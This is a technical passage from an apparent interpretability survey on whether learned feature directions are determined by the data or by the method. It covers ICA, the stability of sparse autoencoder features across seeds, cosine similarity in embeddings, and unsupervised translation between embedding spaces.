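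Two networks share an axis only if both learned a similar feature and something placed that feature on an axis in each. The data may well explain why they learned similar features. The experiments trace the placement to activation functions and, less certainly, to Adam, which most language models have in common because engineers chose them. A shared neuron is therefore weaker evidence for a natural abstraction than it seems, and the absence of shared neurons is not evidence against one. For example, two of Bird's networks with differently tilted activation functions could both distinguish sea from woodland without having an axis in common. Detecting the shared feature would require comparing directions instead of neurons, with some way of choosing the directions that doesn't rely on the axes.

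## Feature directions found by independence and sparsity

The shape of the data can provide feature directions without using a network's neurons. The representations of many inputs form a cloud of points, and rotating the representation rotates the cloud, along with any corners or spikes it has. A rule that finds these corners or spikes will therefore pick out the same properties of the inputs whatever axes the network uses. One such rule looks for directions whose values are independent of one another. Another looks for a set of directions that can represent each input using only a few of them.

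### Round clouds and square ones

Suppose x and y are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The density at a point is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. After any rotation, the new coordinates are therefore also independent and Gaussian, so we cannot identify the original axes from the data.

Now let x and y be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the cloud fills a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2, which are uncorrelated but not independent. When u is close to its maximum of 1.41, v must be close to 0, but when u is 0, v can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. Only axes parallel to the square's sides give independent coordinates.

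Kurtosis, which earlier helped to detect special axes in transformers, can find these directions too. For the round cloud it is 3 at every angle. For the square, in a direction at an angle θ to one side, it is

3 − 1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is 1.8 along the sides and 2.4 along the diagonals. Adding independent variables together generally makes the result more like a bell curve, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones.

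### When independence fixes the axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) turns this into a general method. It assumes that an observed vector x is a linear mixture of hidden sources, x = As, where A is an invertible square matrix and the entries of s are independent. ICA first whitens the data, stretching it until its variance is the same in every direction. This leaves only an unknown rotation between the data and the sources, so ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

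Suppose the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Then, by the identifiability theorem, any invertible linear map of x that yields independent coordinates recovers the sources, apart from their order, signs and units.

To see why, we can write the new coordinates as s′ = Bs. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore appears in only one entry of s′. A single Gaussian source can't appear in two entries either, because it would make them correlated. So B has one nonzero number in each row and column, and can only reorder, rescale or flip the sources.

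In the rotated tiles example, neither coordinate alone separated plain from striped. If the four kinds of tile are equally common, size and pattern are independent and neither is Gaussian, so ICA recovers both. It would also recover them after any other invertible linear map, because it takes its basis from the data alone. But the theorem requires independent sources, so it would no longer guarantee that ICA finds size and pattern if small tiles were plain more often than large ones.

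The theorem fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, we can convert each of two independent uniform sources to a standard Gaussian variable with an increasing function, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert each result back to a uniform variable. The two new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources, so we can't identify the original pair from independence alone. Recovering the sources from a nonlinear mixture therefore requires further assumptions. Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues showed in 2019 that observing another variable, such as time, can be enough if the sources are independent given that variable and their distributions change with it in sufficiently varied ways.

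### Independent axes in word embeddings

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA separately to word embeddings from seven languages, using 50,000 words and 300 dimensions for each. It then used translations to pair axes across languages by correlation. Many paired axes shared a recognisable meaning, such as first names, plants, or ships and the sea. In English, "ferrari" had large values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things. Axes from principal component analysis matched far less well. ICA axes also matched between English word embeddings and BERT, and among five image networks.

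A translation test better shows how much the languages share. A rotation fitted to known translations found the right word in the other language 85% of the time, while the ICA axes did so 19% of the time. When Yamagiwa and colleagues rotated and stretched each language's vectors at random, the fitted rotation's accuracy fell to 19% and ICA's stayed the same. So linear changes of coordinates don't affect ICA, as the theorem implies, but its matched axes capture only part of what the embeddings have in common.

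With a second set of embeddings, ICA scored 43% both before and after the random changes. Yamagiwa and colleagues think the score was higher probably because this set came already aligned across languages. But the random changes would have undone that alignment, and the score did not fall, so some other difference between the two sets is a more likely cause.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, later tested whether ICA finds the same axes each time it is run on one language. They ran it ten times on each of three languages and grouped similar axes from different runs. Out of 300 groups, 118 were highly reproducible in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. They then compared the best 118 axes of each language and found 47 groups that crossed languages, 26 of which included all three. Five trilingual participants judged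 whether matched axes were similar enough, but they agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

This is less than the earlier title's "universal geometry" suggests, but 26 shared axes are still too many to dismiss. The theorem assumes exact independence and unlimited data. If a direction is nearly Gaussian or the sources are dependent, different runs can produce different rotations. The newer *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average stability across eight runs on each of four embedding models, so the result varies with the data and the model.

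Researchers have also begun using ICA on language models again. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found that standard ICA met its convergence test in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. They raised this to 10 by dividing every activation vector by its length and accepting layers where most components had settled. Standard ICA is unaffected by any invertible linear map of the activations. With the division, it is still unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but stretching the activations along one direction can change the result because it changes their relative lengths.

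### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical ICA can't return more directions than the representation has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that networks probably encode more features than that, and that the features may not be independent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid both restrictions. An SAE is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations of a larger one. It handles each activation vector h as follows:

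- The encoder gives every feature a score, W_enc h + b_enc. There are usually many times more features than dimensions.
- An activation function sets most scores to zero. ReLU removes the negative ones, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The result is the sparse code z.
- The decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary.

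Training adjusts the weights to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because k limits the number of active features. Analysts usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

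Three features can fit in two dimensions this way, for example with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with h. If the second feature has a strength of 2 and the others are absent, the scores are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0), and the decoder recovers h exactly. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is only half as long as h. The method works well only if few features are active together.

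### What the loss fixes

Reconstruction alone would leave the features undetermined. For any invertible matrix B,

Wz = (WB)(B⁻¹z),

so a dictionary of mixed directions with compensating codes reproduces the same activations. The penalty removes most of this freedom. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees, both have a penalty of 1.41.

Yao and colleagues point out that the only mixtures that leave such a penalty unchanged are reorderings and changes of sign. In two dimensions, the codes with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1 form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. A linear map that preserves the penalty must map the diamond onto itself, corners to corners, so it can only swap the axes or flip them. The same argument works in higher dimensions. ReLU also rules out the flips, since it allows no negative codes.

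Even so, training may not have a single best answer. The penalty for the code (1, 1) falls from 2 to 1.41 under the same rotation, so merging two features lowers the loss when they usually occur together. There can also be many dictionaries that no small adjustment improves, in which case the random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

The reconstruction error also depends on the coordinates. If we multiply the activations by A, we can keep the codes the same by multiplying the dictionary by A and adjusting the encoder. But an error r becomes Ar, and its squared length stays the same for every r only if A is a rotation. Suppose a small dictionary can record only one property of the tiles. In the original coordinates, leaving out pattern adds 2.5² = 6.25 to the squared error per tile and leaving out size adds 5² = 25, so the dictionary records size. After we divide the first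 coordinate by five, leaving out size adds only 1, so the dictionary records pattern.

In a transformer's residual stream, other weights can compensate only for rotation and uniform scaling. Neither is a problem for dictionary learning, because rotation doesn't change the loss and the analyst can correct for uniform scaling by adjusting λ. For attention keys, other weights can also compensate for stretching some directions more than others, so two versions of the same model could yield different dictionaries.

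### Discovered or made by the method

On one reading, a network has a definite set of features and the SAE discovers them. On the other, SAE features are artefacts, one useful way among many of dividing up the activations, and the method largely determines which one we get. The readings lead to different predictions:

| Change | If features are discovered | If features are artefacts |
|---|---|---|
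| New random seed | The same features return | Many features differ |
| Larger dictionary | New features join the old ones | Old features split, merge or disappear |
| Stretched activations | Features follow the stretch and respond to the same inputs | Features respond to different inputs |

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence for discovery than it may seem, because a method that always returned the network's neurons would also give the same result with every seed. Disagreement is more informative, since two different dictionaries can't both be the one correct list of features.

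### The same model with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

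Two studies repeated the test with more runs or settings. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels. Both studies compared only decoder directions.

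| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Condition for agreement | Share that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Cosine of 0.7 in encoder and decoder, two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Cosine of 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs | About half |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Cosine of 0.7 in both other runs | 64%, 56% and 3% for k = 64, 128 and 256 |

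A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and no pair reached 0.7 when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, since they can be 46 degrees apart. Lim and colleagues therefore also compared when the matched features were active. At k = 64 and 128, the features' activation strengths had a median correlation of 0.90 across the text, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches do seem to be the same feature.

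All three studies kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably increases agreement between runs. More seeds and longer training helped only partly. With nine runs, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features reappeared in at most one run in twenty, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

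The collapse in stability at k = 256 is consistent with sparsity helping to fix the axes. Pythia-70m's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active features is hardly sparse and does little to favour one basis over another. Many features had also stopped responding to any input, but this doesn't fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the remaining features were stable.

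A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues counts against the artefact reading. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The trained model's reproducible features therefore depend on something it learned, not only on the SAE's design. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well for the random model, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature was there to discover. Paulo and Belrose likewise found features with good descriptions that appeared in only one run, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

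### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature may fail to reappear because the new SAE missed that part of the activation space or because it covered it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Each run's unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs.

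They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in directions spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the same plane but represented it with different directions. A plane can therefore be reproducible even though no particular basis for it is.

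This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it causes all the instability in real models. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports greater instability in networks trained to solve physical equations, where the average cosine between matched features was only about 0.35. *PhysSAE* attributes this to different but equally valid decompositions.

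Removing the stable features, those that reappear, from GPT-2's reconstructed activations also harmed its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases or to a word's function in a sentence. The view that the features are artefacts therefore fits a sizeable minority of them better than it fits the dictionary as a whole.

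Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs, and this predicted stability better than any other single measure they tried. They had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives. Crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover in detail. The finding does not contradict the artificial example, since having close neighbours is different from lying in a low-dimensional subspace, but it does show that crowding alone doesn't make a feature arbitrary.

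### Making dictionaries agree

The choice of activation function strongly affects stability. In the table, stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs on GPT-2, and unstable ones in at most 5%. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and hierarchical TopK requires one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
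|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations least well. It may be stable because its features are closer to the network's own, or only because its penalty allows fewer solutions. These numbers are consistent with both explanations.

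Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by pooling features from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. But this training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead constrains the SAE's weights during training.

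### Feature splitting

Changing the size of the dictionary tests the discovery reading in a different way, because the features could be perfectly stable at each size and still differ between sizes. Earlier work at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

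Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose cosine with everything in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Features above 0.7 tended to increase it, because they duplicated something already there, and had to replace their counterparts instead. (For Gemma 2, a larger model, the threshold was 0.4.)

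The discovery reading predicts the missing features. It is also compatible with splitting if concepts form a hierarchy, as "dog" divides into breeds. We would then have to give up the idea of one correct level of detail, but could still hold that each level is real.

The harder cases are features that combine several others. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with one active. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, and so has a lower loss, even if colour and shape are independent.

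Sparsity and independence pick out different directions for the tiles. Measured from their average, the tiles lie at (±5, ±2.5). A dictionary with the four features "small", "large", "plain" and "striped" needs two features for each tile, with a total strength of 7.5. A dictionary with one feature for each kind of tile needs only one, with a strength of 5.6. Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct the tiles perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second. Given the same four points, ICA returns size and pattern. Each answer is correct by its own method's definition of a good set of directions.

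Liu and Han found that many directions identified by independent component analysis (ICA) in language models line up with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but some have no close counterpart. ICA directions often responded strongly to a range of words related to a concept, while SAE features more often responded to particular words.

To look for combined features in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained "meta-SAEs" on the feature directions of other SAEs. One feature for Einstein decomposed into directions including scientists, Germany and famous people. The components resembled features from smaller SAEs, which supports the view that larger SAEs combine features that smaller ones represent separately. But this doesn't show that the components are the true units, because a meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose dictionary size someone had to choose. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether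 such units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

In larger dictionaries, a general feature can also fail to respond to some members of its category. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a feature for words beginning with L can stay inactive on "lion" when "lion" has its own feature. Leaving the general feature inactive makes the code sparser.

The effect of dictionary size on agreement between seeds is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary from 16,384 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. If larger dictionaries were approaching one complete list of features, we would expect a more consistent trend.

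### Stretched activations and different models

There is less evidence on scaling. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the usual reconstruction error rᵀr with rᵀ(Σ + cI)^(−α) r, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. At α = 0 this is the ordinary error, and at α = 1 it is close to training on whitened activations, so directions with little variance count about as much as the rest. Raising α made the SAEs more consistent across seeds, but they explained much less of the variance. Part of this drop is expected, because variance explained is measured on the original scale.

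This shows that scaling affects which dictionaries are reproducible, as the artefact reading predicts. But the comparison was between dictionaries trained from different seeds with the same loss. To test the prediction about inputs directly, one would train SAEs before and after a known stretch and check whether their features still respond to the same words.

Feature directions from SAEs trained on different models can't be meaningfully compared by cosine similarity, because the models' axes need not correspond. Researchers instead compare when the features are active on the same text, or how the features within each dictionary relate to one another. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that SAE feature spaces recur across models, especially in middle layers.

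Lim and colleagues' evidence across models concerns which features are stable, not what they represent. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70m to predict stability from six measures, including crowding. Given one stable and one unstable feature from GPT-2, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. But the 77% result required rescaling the measures using GPT-2's averages and spreads. With Pythia's averages and spreads, the classifier was right 41% of the time, worse than guessing, because one measure based on squared error varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia.

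## Text embeddings: arbitrary cosines and translation between models

A cosine between two vectors is informative only if something fixes the angles in the space. This matters especially for embeddings, because people use their cosines directly. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole input, such as a sentence, a film or a customer, and an encoder is the network that computes it. A search engine, for example, may embed a query and return the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosines with it. But some training procedures leave the cosines undetermined, so a high cosine may not mean that two things are alike.

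### The same predictions with different neighbours

Suppose a film service predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Film A is at (1, 1), film B at (1, −1) and film C at (0.2, 1), and one user is at (3, 1). As with queries and keys in attention, we can triple the first coordinate of every film and divide that of every user by three without changing any prediction. The cosines do change:

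| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for A, B and C | 4, 2, 1.6 | 4, 2, 1.6 |
| Cosine of A with B | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cosine of A with C | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Cosines of the user with A, B and C | 0.89, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.89, 0.45, 0.97 |

Before the change, the film most similar to A is C, and afterwards it is B. C also becomes the user's best match by cosine, although the model still predicts that the user will like C least.

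### When training fixes the cosines

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyse this freedom in matrix factorisation, a linear method for recommending items. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording what each user has consumed. The model approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item vectors, and a user's vector is the sum of the rows of A for the items that the user consumed. Two common training objectives are

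‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² and ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. If D is a diagonal matrix of stretch factors, we can replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ without changing the product. Rotating A and B together also leaves it unchanged. Every invertible linear map is a combination of rotations and stretches, so this objective does not determine the angle between any two items.

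The second objective penalises user vectors and item vectors separately. In the film example, the squared lengths of the user and the three films add up to 15.04 before the change and 23.36 after it, so the two versions no longer have the same loss. Steck and colleagues show that this objective determines the solution up to rotation, and rotation doesn't change cosines.

Under the first objective, some choices of D give bizarre results. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another makes the cosines between users the same as those between the rows of the raw table, as if the model had learned nothing about which items go together. When Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three moderate choices of D gave very different cosines between the items. They used simulated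 data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items.

In deep learning, the first objective corresponds to randomly hiding parts of the input during training, and the second resembles weight decay, which keeps weights small. Deep networks often combine such methods, so Steck and colleagues expect cosines from these networks to have similar problems. Their proofs cover only linear models, however, and don't show whether the unique cosines from the second objective are the best measure of similarity. One remedy is to compute cosines between the rows of XABᵀ, which D can't affect. Another is to train the model on cosines.

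*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem comes from not normalising the vectors. If training keeps every vector at length 1, we can no longer triple one coordinate, because most vectors would then have the wrong length. Bouhsine extends this to vectors normalised after training, provided that the training objective was suitable. This condition is essential, because computing a cosine already normalises the vectors, so normalising the film vectors after training would only reproduce the cosines in the table. The argument does apply to the many text encoders trained on cosines between texts, because the cosine is the prediction and so can't change while the predictions stay the same.

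### How much the predictions determine

Language models also make predictions from dot products. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give an output y, such as the next word, the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the model's final representation of the input x, g(y) is a vector for the output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers can all take this form. We can apply any invertible linear map to f without changing the probabilities if we change g to compensate. Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models give the same probabilities, their representations f and f′ can differ only by such a map, so f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A.

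The proof compares two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Dividing their probabilities removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

[g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)]·f′(x) = [g(y₁) − g(y₂)]·f(x).

If the representations have M dimensions, M pairs of outputs give M such equations. We can solve them for f′(x) if the M differences are linearly independent in each model, and the solution is a fixed matrix times f(x). This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, far more than the number of dimensions in its representations. The two models must also have the same number of dimensions and assign exactly the same probabilities to the outputs.

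The model's predictions therefore determine which groups of embeddings can be separated linearly, but cosines can differ between versions of the model that make the same predictions. Separately trained models never agree exactly, but Roeder and colleagues report that the models' representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee representations that are similar up to a linear map. The paper compares predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. Suppose a classifier has one output vector per class, arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and represents each image by a vector that points roughly along the spoke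 for its class. A second classifier has the spokes in a different order, and its image vectors have moved with them. If the spokes are long, both classifiers are almost certain of the same class for every image, so their predictions nearly coincide. Yet for some orders no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations, never exceeded 0.001.

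Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The networks had test losses of 1.18 and 1.19, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55, so equally good models can differ by more than a linear map. Their predictions were not nearly equal, however, since the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, which forces ten classes into some order around a circle. Larger representations have more room and may have this problem less.

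KL divergence is a weak test because it gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs, while the proof uses the probability ratios of all the outputs it compares. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance between models that also counts differences among unlikely outputs, and prove that models have similar representations when this distance is small. With M dimensions, the guarantee is informative only for distances below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. Their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

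The choice of training loss matters in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, report that students trained to minimise KL divergence can match a teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match the differences between the teacher's logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities, preserved these concepts better.

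### Choosing an inner product for a reason

If the predictions leave all angles open, one can still look for another reason to prefer one geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Language and gender are separable, because we can change "king" to "queen" (gender), "roi" (language) or "reine" (both). Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. They look for an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles, that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

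This requirement leaves many inner products to choose from. They add the assumption that separable concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, and fix the remaining scales by convention. They arrive at

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where u and v are differences between output vectors, and Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening those vectors, which is also the first step of ICA, and then taking the ordinary dot product. If an invertible linear map A changes the coordinates, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and every A cancels, so the angles do not depend on the coordinates.

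Size and pattern are separable for the four tiles. The map (x, y) → (x + y, y) leaves the step from small to large at (10, 0) but changes the step from plain to striped from (0, 5) to (5, 5), so the ordinary angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees. With Σ computed from equal numbers of each tile, the two steps are perpendicular under the new inner product both before and after the map. If instead three quarters of the small tiles are plain and three quarters of the large ones are striped, size and pattern are still separable, because we can change a tile's size without changing its pattern. But they are now correlated, and the angle between the two steps under the new inner product is 120 degrees.

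The geometry is therefore reliable only to the extent that the independence assumption holds. A vocabulary doesn't contain every combination of concepts equally often, and drawing words uniformly counts a rare fragment as much as a common word. The proposal still improves on using the ordinary dot product without explanation, because it includes an explicit condition that would justify the angles. For many purposes, we may not need angles. Yao and colleagues point out that none of the common versions of the linear representation hypothesis requires an inner product, and that researchers usually introduce one only when gathering evidence, for example when they compare directions by cosine.

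### Translating without paired texts

Two encoders may also produce similar angles between texts but use different coordinates. If we know some texts' vectors in both spaces, we can fit a map from one space to the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to learn such a map without any paired vectors. They conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of input come to share enough structure to make this possible. This conjecture is a stronger form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

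Their method, vec2vec, starts with the vectors of a million passages from one encoder and those of a million different passages from the other. An adapter for each encoder maps its vectors into a shared space. A common network processes them there, and further adapters map the results into either encoder's space. Training imposes four requirements:

- Translated vectors should look like real ones. Separate networks learn to tell the two apart, and the translator learns to prevent this. The same applies to vectors from the two encoders in the shared space.
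- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space should be unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- Dot products between texts should stay about the same after translation.

The translation's success shows that the two encoders' vectors form clouds with similar irregularities. If the clouds were round, a translator could add an arbitrary rotation and still meet all four requirements while assigning the wrong vector to every text.

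Jha and colleagues tested five text encoders on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the same backbone network, BERT. Translation between these three was hardly necessary, since untranslated vectors identified the right text at least 99% of the time. The three probably started from the same trained weights and kept much of the same basis, like the image networks with copied early blocks. GTR and Granite have other backbones, and untranslated vectors did no better than chance between encoders with different backbones. The table shows how often vec2vec ranked the right text first for such pairs, and for two further models.

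| Test | Number of candidates | Right text first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| GTE to and from Qwen, a model 37 times larger | 1,024 | 88–92% |
| Text encoders to CLIP, which was trained on images and text | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| CLIP to text encoders | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The results on Natural Questions are impressive, but on medical records the translators were much less accurate, though still well above chance. Training was also unstable. When the encoders had different backbones, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within 10 epochs, compared with 14 of 15 when they had the same backbone. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, and someone without paired texts would need another way to recognise a successful run. The method also needs many vectors. Its accuracy in translating from GTE to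 GTR was 1% with 10,000 GTE vectors and 81% with 50,000.

Jha and colleagues also report cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 between translated vectors and the true ones on Natural Questions, but these are less informative than the rankings. From GTR to E5, vec2vec and Gromov–Wasserstein matching, the method used earlier to match GPT-4's colours with people's, both scored 0.83. Yet vec2vec ranked the right text first 84% of the time, while the matching method almost never did. The cosines probably miss this difference because all of an encoder's vectors share a large component. Dar (2025) finds in *mini-vec2vec* that the average vector accounts for about 30% to 70% of an embedding's length, so a method can get a high cosine by returning something close to the average for every text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check for whether cosines are reliable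 for a given encoder.

The translations do preserve some meaning. Jha and colleagues reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For some pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed information about the original email. This standard is lenient, but the result still makes a leaked database of embeddings a privacy risk, even if nobody knows which encoder produced it.

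### A map that is nearly a rotation

Vec2vec's translators are nonlinear, so their success alone doesn't show that two spaces differ by only a rotation. Dar tested this more directly with a simpler method. It subtracts each encoder's average vector, scales all vectors to length 1, and then proceeds as follows:

- K-means finds 20 clusters in each space, and a search matches the clusters of one space to those of the other by their patterns of mutual cosines. The method repeats this 30 times to average out bad matches.
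- Each text gets a new description, consisting of its cosines with the cluster centres. These descriptions are comparable between the spaces because rotation doesn't affect them.
- The method pairs each vector with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space whose descriptions are most similar, and fits a rotation to these pairs.
- It applies the rotation, finds new neighbours and fits again, averaging successive rotations.

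Dar's method, which uses clusters as landmarks, ranked the right text first 96% to 100% of the time for all 20 ordered pairs of the five text encoders. It had 60,000 passages and used about 52,000 of them for fitting. From GTR to E5 it scored 98%, where vec2vec had scored 84%. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then an occasional run reached only about 90%. Dar used vec2vec's published scores rather than rerunning it, but the result independently supports the claim that unpaired translation between these encoders is possible. Dar also suggests that ICA axes might serve as landmarks in place of clusters.

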